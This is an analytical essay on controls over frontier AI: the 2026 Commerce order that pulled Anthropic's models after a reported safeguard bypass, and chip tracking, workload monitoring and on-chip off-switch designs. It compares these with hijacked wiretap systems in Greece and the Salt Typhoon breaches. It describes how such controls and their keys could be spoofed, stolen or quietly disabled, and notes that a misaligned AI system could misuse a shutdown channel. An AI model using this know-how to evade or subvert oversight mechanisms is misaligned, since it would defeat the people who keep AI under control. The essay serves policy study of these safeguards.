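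Commerce could argue that access to Fable amounts to a slow release, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers (a practice called distillation). But the rules exclude finished programs from the exports that can take place inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code. If that slow and difficult reconstruction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

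No court appears to have settled this. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

Commerce let Mythos 5 return on 26 June for a listed set of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

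Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- prompt warning of serious safeguard failures and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

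It also trained a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but refuses harmless requests more often.

### Whether the June order was a reasonable precaution

Kessler told Congress that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks". There is a decent case for the order. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and someone had just reported a way past them. At first, officials may not have known whether the problem was narrow or general. If it was general, each day of access could have helped attackers, while a pause was easy to reverse. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that officials may have feared a China-linked group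 would use the technique, though this rests on anonymous sources.

The known facts about the bypass make it look much less alarming. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to show how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same weaknesses and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, most of which are on public sale, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check it. Anthropic also says that testers from Commerce's AI centre agreed that its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

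Even if the danger was real, the order was poorly suited to it. An American criminal could have used the bypass without breaching the letter's terms, and that gap closed only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to fix security holes. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) objects that Commerce gave OpenAI a competitive advantage by not applying the same control to GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities.

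That does not necessarily mean favouritism. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A request is easier to refuse than an order, but Anthropic may also have received a request before its order. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted calls to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those calls came before 12 June, the letter was less of a surprise than its timing suggests.

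Amazon's role raises a question about regulatory capture, since it sells access to Anthropic's models and also makes its own. At the hearing, Kessler would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". No public evidence shows that Amazon acted in bad faith, and companies should report security flaws in each other's products. But because Commerce gave no written reasons, nobody outside government could tell whether the decision was sound or a favour to a competitor.

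Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) discuss the two cases together in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. They call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and, at worst, unconstitutional. The charge of unconstitutionality is aimed at the Pentagon. EFF had supported Anthropic in the California lawsuit.

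"Haphazard" seems a fair word for the June order. The Commerce Department kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days under a regulation about military intelligence. A pause of a few days while testers checked Amazon's report would have been easy to defend. Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe models, but complained that this order did not follow a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

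### How each dispute was corrected

Anthropic was unusually well placed to resist the government. It was worth nearly $1 trillion and could afford two lawsuits at once. In the D.C. Circuit alone, 149 former judges supported it, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. A small developer would probably have given in, and a company in a country without independent courts might have had no choice.

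There may also be cases that only the government and the companies know about. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and this one became public because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. A company that quietly complies leaves little trace, and so does an official who considers misusing a power and decides against it. Two known cases are therefore not enough to tell whether abuse is common or rare. They also aren't evidence of how officials would behave in the emergency that kill switches are meant for, because no model was out of control in either case.

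They are more informative about correction. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic waited 27 days for temporary relief and exactly six months for a final ruling, and the correction is still incomplete. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's order remained in force after the D.C. Circuit ruled. However, the designation under the 2018 law also remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

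Negotiating over the export order was faster than litigation, which mattered because Anthropic was losing customers every day. Bove notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid open hostility with the government. But a settlement does not establish whether the order was lawful, and Commerce can still send a similar order to another AI company. Some members of Congress questioned the order within a week in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), but their letter could not reverse it.

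Under an executive order signed in June, developers can volunteer to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. S&P Global reports that when a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not. The scheme is still formally voluntary, but a company that declines now has to consider whether the bureau will use those tools against it.

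## What chip tracking and on-chip off-switches let their controller see and do

The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but it could not shut the model down directly. Controls built into chips could change that. Depending on the design, an overseer could locate a chip, learn what it is computing, limit how much it computes or disable it. A dishonest overseer could do far more with some of these powers than with others, yet people often argue about "chip tracking" and "kill switches" as if they were one proposal.

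### Knowing where a chip is

In location verification, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored on the chip and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. The signal can't travel faster than light (c, about 300,000 km per second) and has to go there and back, so if the exchange takes t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 from the server. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

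A smuggler cannot easily cheat this test. Slow cables, busy routers and deliberate delays can only make a chip look farther from the server than it is, but someone who has moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen needs it to look closer to Singapore. To do that, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server.

The required reply time depends on the server's distance from China. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is outside China. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to show the same thing. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that the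 method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country the chip is in, but not the building.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply could mean that the chip has been moved or just that the network is bad, so someone has to investigate and decide which. A dishonest server operator could add a delay and report that a lawful customer's chips had failed the test. The customer would need a second server, run by someone else, to show that the report was false.

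The overseer gains fairly little from location checks beyond the ability to make false accusations. Over time it builds a map of who has chips and where. A competitor or a foreign military might want that map, and a small research group could no longer keep its computers private. But the map doesn't show what anyone is computing, and large data centres are hard to hide anyway.

Nvidia already has a tool for tracking chip locations, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines signal delays with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The overseer here is a company, but the US government can benefit from the data it collects.

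### Knowing what a chip computes

A location check can't show whether a chip is being used to design a drug or a weapon. To find out, an overseer has to look at the work the chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms, describes several ways to do this.

Cloud companies already collect some of the information for billing. They know which chips a customer rents and for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Software that researchers trained on data like this recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when customers disguise what they are doing.

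Software that detects AI training with 95% accuracy could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. The software also cannot distinguish a training run that will produce a dangerous model from one that will produce a translation app. An overseer that starts with billing records will therefore soon have good reasons to ask for more, such as the customer's identity, data or code.

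Some proposed hardware would let its controller see much more. In one design, a "guarantee processor" sits in a tamper-proof case between the AI chip and the outside world, and monitors every instruction and data transfer. An overseer could use it to measure exactly how much computing a company does. If a dishonest overseer could also change the processor's software, they might be able to copy the company's model or its customers' private data. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, but engineers designed these for debugging, so a chip's owner could probably tamper with them.

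Misuse of workload inspection would also be harder to notice than misuse of location checks. A company would complain if its chips wrongly failed a location test, but it might never find out that an official had quietly passed its research to a competitor. Workload inspection therefore depends more heavily on the assumption that the people who control it will use it only for its stated purpose.

### Slowing a chip or stopping it

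The most detailed public design for an off-switch comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks all over the chip. Each block controls some simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's "usage allowance" is zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
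2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes this to the authoriser, who holds the private key.
3. The authoriser signs the number with the private key, which produces a licence valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has permanently wired into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
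5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, that part of the chip stops.

The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the block will almost certainly never generate the same number twice. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To unlock a chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more.

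To turn a chip off, the authoriser stops issuing licences for it. Petrie chose this because a thief could keep a chip offline and shielded, where no "off" signal would reach it. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a network failure does not stop lawful users, but a runaway model would then have days of computing left. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but any long failure at the authoriser would then cut off all its customers. Since allowances go back to zero when the power goes off, a data centre recovering from a blackout would need new licences before its AI chips could do anything.

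The same machinery can slow a chip down. If a chip running at full speed uses U units a day and the authoriser grants only G, the chip can run at full speed for at most a fraction G/U of the day. A dishonest authoriser could give a favoured company everything it asked for, give a rival 80%, and claim to be rationing. The rival would notice, but would find it harder to prove abuse than if its chips had been shut off.

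Petrie's design protects the chip from its owner, from thieves and perhaps from some governments, but it gives the owner no protection from the authoriser. Petrie suggests that the authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries with a treaty, and leaves open how it would decide. That is reasonable for an engineering paper, but it means the safety of the whole arrangement depends on whoever holds the private key.

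Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip that relied on it. Petrie's remedies include encrypted backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to use a key. These measures help protect the keys, but replacing a corrupt authoriser looks harder. The manufacturer wires the public key into the circuit, so a chip's owner cannot switch to a new authoriser unless the designers included a spare key held by someone else.

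One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day. No committee can review that many one by one, so software would have to sign them, and whoever set the software's rules would control the chips from day to day.

This off-switch would reveal less than workload monitoring, since the authoriser needs to know who is asking for a licence but not what they will compute. The authoriser could therefore have great power over a company's chips while knowing little about its work. This protects privacy, but it would also make it hard for an honest authoriser to tell which chips to stop.

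Nobody can use such a switch yet. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that on-chip mechanisms of this type lack working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them fully, and that spreading them widely enough would take another four years. Ansari finds that, across the field, the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

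### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the mildest of these powers in the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the original cosponsors included Ted Lieu, who later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act.

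The bill's requirements have since become looser. The version Huizenga introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have made Commerce require location verification on covered chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different text in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That text gives Commerce a year, lets it choose the method, and applies to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country.

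The July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee named three methods: inspections, company certificates and signal-based checks. None of these would let anyone disable a chip, but the draft's list also included other mechanisms of the Commerce Secretary's choosing.

A study could lead to further mechanisms. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version Huizenga offered in June for the annual defence bill, would require Commerce to begin assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law took effect. Commerce would consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the public. The study's stated purpose, verifying whether someone has diverted a chip, is fairly narrow.

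The bill may be too weak even for that purpose. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not say that they must be random or at short notice. A smuggler who knew the date could put the right chips in the right building for a day.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. This year's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House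 set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

Supporters of the bill mostly defend it as a way to keep chips from China. The committee's text covers only chips abroad, so it would do little about misalignment risk at American companies, which build many of the most capable models in US data centres. Anyone who backs the bill as a first step towards controlling dangerous AI is therefore counting on later steps.

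### Nvidia's objection and the replies

In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls hardware controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia accepts software that tracks or manages chips if the customer knows about it and agrees.

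This objection is strong against an off-switch like Petrie's, in which one stolen key could unlock a whole batch of chips and one lost key could disable them. It is much weaker against location checks, because a hacker who took over a location server could learn where chips are and file false reports but could not use the server to turn off a hospital's scanners.

Supporters of the bill reply that the technology exists and that Nvidia knows it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*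 (2026). Foster's account became more credible two weeks later, when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

That decision also weakened Nvidia's distinction between optional software and imposed controls. A neocloud can presumably refuse the software only by giving up Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said the requirement was meant "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

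The Chinese government has treated these controls as a threat from the beginning. In 2025 its internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains when US lawmakers moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill in July 2026.

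China has a motive to make such accusations because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but the worry has some basis. A buyer cannot easily inspect 80 billion transistors to confirm that a chip reports its location and does nothing else. Petrie suggests checking for hidden circuits by taking apart and photographing a sample of the finished chips, which few buyers could do. Most foreign customers therefore have to trust Nvidia and the US government about what a tracked chip can do.

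### Whether tracking makes stronger controls easier to add

How much tracking helps in building an off-switch depends a lot on which kind of tracking Commerce chooses. Inspections and company certificates add nothing to the chip, so they don't make an off-switch technically easier to build. Signal-based checks need a secret key in each chip, software that the owner cannot alter, and regular contact with a trusted server, all of which an off-switch could also use. Petrie mentions an earlier proposal to run an off-switch on security hardware already in chips, as the fastest way to deploy one. For chips with suitable hardware, moving from tracking to disabling might only take a software update.

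Petrie's embedded version is different because manufacturers would have to design it into new chips. Chips already in use could not acquire it, and the industry, foreign buyers and Congress would have years to notice and object. These obstacles offer more protection than a clause saying that a tracking law should not be read as requiring kill switches. Such a clause limits only that law, and a later Congress can pass another.

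Tracking could also reduce the need for stronger controls, because officials who can tell which chips have gone missing have less reason to ban sales to a whole country or demand an off-switch. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warned of abuses in 2024 but still favoured some controls on computing, and location checks are among the narrowest available.

The events of November 2026 suggest that the more immediate pressure is to expand what controllers can see. A location check will correctly place a chip in Malaysia even while a Chinese company rents it over the internet, so officials who want to control such rentals need to know who the customers are. On 16 November Commerce announced that overseas data centres would need a licence to supply more than a set amount of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Within two weeks The Information reported that Nvidia was asking neoclouds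 for lists of their customers, and how much computing each one needed, before allocating any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes these checks to export controls, but the checks also give Nvidia commercially valuable information about companies that depend on it for supply.

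## When access built for the authorities is taken over by others

Nvidia's warning that chip controls would be a gift to hackers is hard to test on chips, because nobody has yet built an on-chip off-switch that a hacker could steal. Telephone networks are probably the best substitute. Most countries require phone companies to build in a way for the police to listen to calls. This is a form of exceptional access, which means the authorities are given a built-in way into a secure system. As with a kill switch, its safety depends on who controls it. The law limits who may use it, but the equipment will work for anyone who can give it the right commands.

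### The Greek wiretaps of 2004–05

In an ordinary wiretap, an official gets a warrant from a court and takes it to the phone company. Vodafone Greece, then the country's largest mobile operator, used telephone exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson, which handled wiretaps with two pieces of software. One recorded every tap that the phone company's staff had requested, and the other carried out the taps by copying each call to a second line. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains that an auditor could compare the taps requested with those carried out and spot any that nobody had requested.

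Vodafone received the software that carried out taps in a routine upgrade in early 2003, but it had not bought the optional software that kept records of them. The Greek decree setting out how to use such equipment did not take effect until March 2005. For about two years, the network therefore contained a wiretapping system that nobody had authority to use and nobody was auditing.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed hidden software that turned on the system and concealed the taps from Vodafone. Copies of the calls went to 14 prepaid mobile phones. According to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*, the intruders targeted 106 customers. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, journalists, peace activists and an employee of the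 US embassy.

Vodafone discovered the taps by luck, after the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and accidentally stopped some customers' text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and Ericsson found a list of tapped numbers and a program equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. By the time Ericsson told Vodafone on 4 March, the taps had been running for seven months.

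Vodafone Greece's response destroyed much of the evidence. Its chief executive had the software removed on 8 March, which almost certainly warned the intruders, who switched off their phones before anyone could trace them. Two days later he told the prime minister's office and the minister of public order, but not the independent authority for communications privacy. In July another upgrade wiped the records of who had logged in to manage the exchanges. Vodafone later threw away the visitors' books for the relevant period under its normal retention policy. The exchanges kept their own activity logs for only five days because Vodafone wanted the storage space for billing data.

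According to EDRi, a digital-rights group, the privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006 for failing to protect its network, and the company called the fine "illegal, unfair and totally groundless". Prevelakis and Spinellis worry that treating operators as culprits encourages them to hide the next break-in. They would prefer a system like aviation safety's, where outside agencies monitor companies closely and investigators focus on what went wrong.

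Nobody has established how many calls the intruders heard or whether someone inside Vodafone helped them. The company's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, was found dead the day after the software was removed. A prosecutor concluded in 2006 that his death was causally linked to the wiretapping but found no sign of a crime, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017). The court ruled that Greece had not investigated the death effectively. The Press Project's *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder* reports on the Greek inquiry that followed.

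The intruders' identity is also unproven, though many people suspect the United States. In The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), a former US intelligence official said that the Greek government had approved American wiretapping for the Olympics, on the understanding that it would end with the games. The official said the National Security Agency (NSA) then secretly turned the system back on. Greek investigators found that someone had put a SIM card from one of the 14 phones into a handset registered to the US embassy. Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official in 2015, and a prosecutor proposed a trial the following year. These are accusations rather than court findings, and the NSA and CIA declined to comment.

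If the former official is right, the Greek government was betrayed by a party it had given access to, and it had no way to check that the access had ended. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, would have had the same weakness, because it would have ended the legal permission but left the equipment in place.

The Intercept also obtained a 2012 NSA presentation about exploiting other countries' lawful wiretapping systems. The presentation listed Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest. The NSA therefore treated such systems as a regular target.

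### Salt Typhoon and the FBI's own systems

The Greek case involved one company and about a hundred phones. In 2024, US officials disclosed much larger break-ins, which they blamed on Salt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese government.

Press reports that October said the hackers had reached the systems that US carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, were more careful in their joint statement in November. They confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also said the hackers had copied some information that was "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders". The statement therefore confirms the theft of information connected with surveillance orders, but not that the hackers could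 place taps of their own.

Even a list of surveillance requests is valuable to a foreign spy agency, because it could reveal which of its agents the FBI has noticed. But SecurityWeek reported in December 2024 that officials thought the hackers wanted to gain deep access to American telecommunications more generally, so the list may not have been their main aim. Intruders may therefore reach a control system during a wider break-in, even if they did not set out to find it.

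The known extent of the hack has grown since then. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine major US telecoms and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies, presumably including many smaller ones. T-Mobile largely escaped the hack. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the cable of a compromised system.

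In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it would have given Congress time to set security standards and prevent the break-ins. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through a prominent weakness the report had identified.

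CISA's handling of the report is still relevant to AI because the AI Kill Switch Act would make CISA responsible for carrying out shutdown orders. An agency that discovers a security flaw in its own shutdown system has a good reason to keep it secret, because publicity would help attackers, but it also has a self-interested reason, which is to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders would find it hard to tell why the agency had kept quiet.

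Three breaches reported in 2026 involved FBI systems or data. In February the FBI began investigating a breach of a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). In September a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for stealing FBI staff data, which exposed analysts working on China, Russia and electronic surveillance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*). In November President Trump acknowledged a hack of the database that police across the country use to track wanted and missing people, but the scope of the hack was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains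 unclear*).

A new AI regulator would probably have less experience than the FBI at keeping out spies. However, reading an agency's files is easier than giving orders in its name, and there is no public evidence that anyone used these breaches to start a wiretap. The Greek intruders operated the system themselves, so their case is the closer parallel to a stolen kill switch.

### The argument over exceptional access

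Police and security experts have argued since the 1990s about whether companies should build a way for the authorities to read encrypted messages. The best-known case against doing so is *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a paper by 15 computer scientists and security specialists. It makes three main technical objections.

- Secure systems increasingly delete each key soon after use, so that a thief who breaks in later can read very little. Exceptional access requires someone to keep a key, or another way in, for as long as the police might want it.
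- A way in for the police makes a system more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Secrecy also makes this feature harder for outsiders to test.
- Whoever holds the keys to many people's data becomes a target worth enormous effort.

They also ask which governments would get access. A company that builds access for the US government will find it hard to refuse the Chinese government. They put the burden of proof on the people who want access, who should have to produce a concrete technical proposal and answer detailed questions about it.

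A month after the paper appeared in a journal, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used a random-number generator based on an NSA design that cryptographers had long suspected of giving the agency a secret way in. Juniper had replaced the suspect value in the design with one of its own. Researchers then found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's value with another that could let them decrypt customers' traffic. The permanently wired public key in Petrie's off-switch would make such a swap much harder.

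Defenders of exceptional access argue that if a judge has approved a search for evidence of child abuse or terrorism, a company's design choices should not make that search impossible. Their best technical reply to critics is that no system is perfectly secure, so access should be judged by how much risk it adds. Large technology companies already guard keys that let them send new software to hundreds of millions of devices, and a thief with one of those keys could do terrible damage. If companies can protect those keys, perhaps they can protect an access key too. William Barr, then US attorney general, argued in 2019 that a slight loss of security was worth a large gain in lawful access.

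Some defenders of police access have also tried to avoid a master key. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add the police to a particular conversation. The company would remain in control, and the police would need its help each time.

Police access would be harder to protect than software updates. A company can keep an update key in a vault and let a few people use it occasionally, and outsiders can inspect the updates afterwards. Police forces would make thousands of access requests in secret, and many more people would need to use the system to handle them. Levy and Robinson's proposal avoids a master key, but the company would still need software that hides a listener from its customers, and an intruder could try to use that software too.

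The phone cases support the critics, but they don't show how often such systems fail, because successful wiretaps and undiscovered break-ins rarely make the news. After Salt Typhoon, the US government itself advised people at high risk of being hacked to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which carriers cannot read.

### How far the lesson applies to AI controls

The answer to Barr's question about added risk depends on the AI control. A law like the AI Kill Switch Act would add a fairly small risk, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. The law would require the company to make that ability reliable and would create a channel for government orders, which an impostor could abuse. An on-chip off-switch would add much more risk, because it would give one key holder a power over other people's computers that nobody has today.

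How often the overseer needs the key also matters. An emergency stop should be rare, so its holder could keep the key offline and require several people to agree before using it. Petrie's authoriser, however, would constantly sign licences for chips that need regular permission to keep working, so it could not keep its signing system offline. Its security problem would be more like that of a busy wiretapping office.

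Abelson and colleagues point out that after the US government dropped its plans in the 1990s, police found other ways to get far more data than before. By contrast, if an AI system is out of control and spreading, there may be no other way to stop it in time. This difference favours the defenders of AI controls, because it can be reasonable to accept a greater risk of theft for a control that has no substitute.

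People would also notice a false shutdown almost at once, whereas the Greek wiretap leaked secrets undetected for seven months. Suppose an intruder sends a convincing fake order at 3 a.m., and a company's night staff turn off a model that several cities use to sort emergency calls. The dispatchers know within a minute that something is wrong, but it takes half an hour to reach an official who can confirm that the order was false, and some patients may need help sooner than that.

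Several kinds of people might want to do this:

- A rival state could turn off the AI systems that protect a country's networks just before attacking them. The sudden loss of Mythos 5 in June is the kind of disruption that an enemy would like to be able to time.
- A criminal could demand a ransom to turn a service back on, or bet against the company's shares before turning it off.
- An insider may not need to break in at all. Italian investigators uncovered an illegal surveillance programme in 2006 that had tapped more than 5,000 people. They said that a phone company's former security chief, who had handled all the authorised wiretap requests, had helped to run it.
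- A competitor could win customers during an outage. It would be taking a huge risk by hacking the switch, so it might prefer to send the overseer a misleading safety report.

A misaligned AI system could also be the unintended user.

Some of these people would rather disable the switch than use it, and they could do so without anyone noticing. The Greek intruders' software hid its activity from Vodafone's engineers. Similar software could make a disabled shutdown system appear to be working, and nobody would find out until an emergency. This is a good argument for the regular shutdown drills that ControlAI proposes, although each drill would also give intruders a chance to watch how the system works.

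A cheaper protection could be modelled on the two lists in Ericsson's design. The overseer could record every order it issues, each company could separately record every shutdown it carries out, and an independent auditor could compare the two. A shutdown missing from the overseer's list would point to an intruder or a mistake, and an order that was never carried out would mean the switch had failed. Neither the overseer nor the company should be able to edit the other's list or delete its own. Vodafone's experience also suggests that staff who find an intruder should contact the auditor before they remove anything.

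## How safety registries acquire new uses

The people who tapped the Greek phones had to break in, but officials who want to use a government register for a new purpose can often get access by asking. Anyone who misuses a registry of AI chips or cloud customers may well have authorized access and a plausible reason for using it.

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a data-processing system's proper purpose. That is, each change looks like a small extension, so nobody debates it, but the result is a different kind of system.

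The documented cases tend to follow four steps:

1. A government collects data for a purpose that most people accept.
2. A new need appears, often in an emergency.
3. Using the existing data is much cheaper than collecting it again.
4. Officials waive, reinterpret or repeal the legal limit, or discover that there never was one.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because the ability to take on new functions is one of their main features.

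### Population registers in wartime

In the 1930s Dutch officials built a population register to follow each person "from cradle to grave", intended for local administration and social research. Germany occupied the country in 1940, and by early 1941 the head of the registration office, J. L. Lentz, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. According to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), these registers and the accompanying identity cards played an important role in the arrests that preceded deportation. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France.

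The three countries differed in other ways, including how the Germans governed them, so the register cannot explain the whole gap. A comparison within the Netherlands is better evidence. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, had avoided registration.

This could happen even if the officials who designed the register were honest, because control of it passed to an invading army. The invaders also had willing help. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson studied, career opportunism and professional zeal seemed to motivate people more than ideology or fear did. An expert who is proud of a register may be eager to show what else it can do.

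US census data acquired a new use under a democratic government. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau released the first of several reports on people of Japanese ancestry, based on the 1940 census. It then gave the army counts for small districts and maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with the evacuation and internment. The law protected each person's answers, but the bureau did not treat it as protecting totals, so it could help the army find the streets where Japanese Americans lived without naming any of them.

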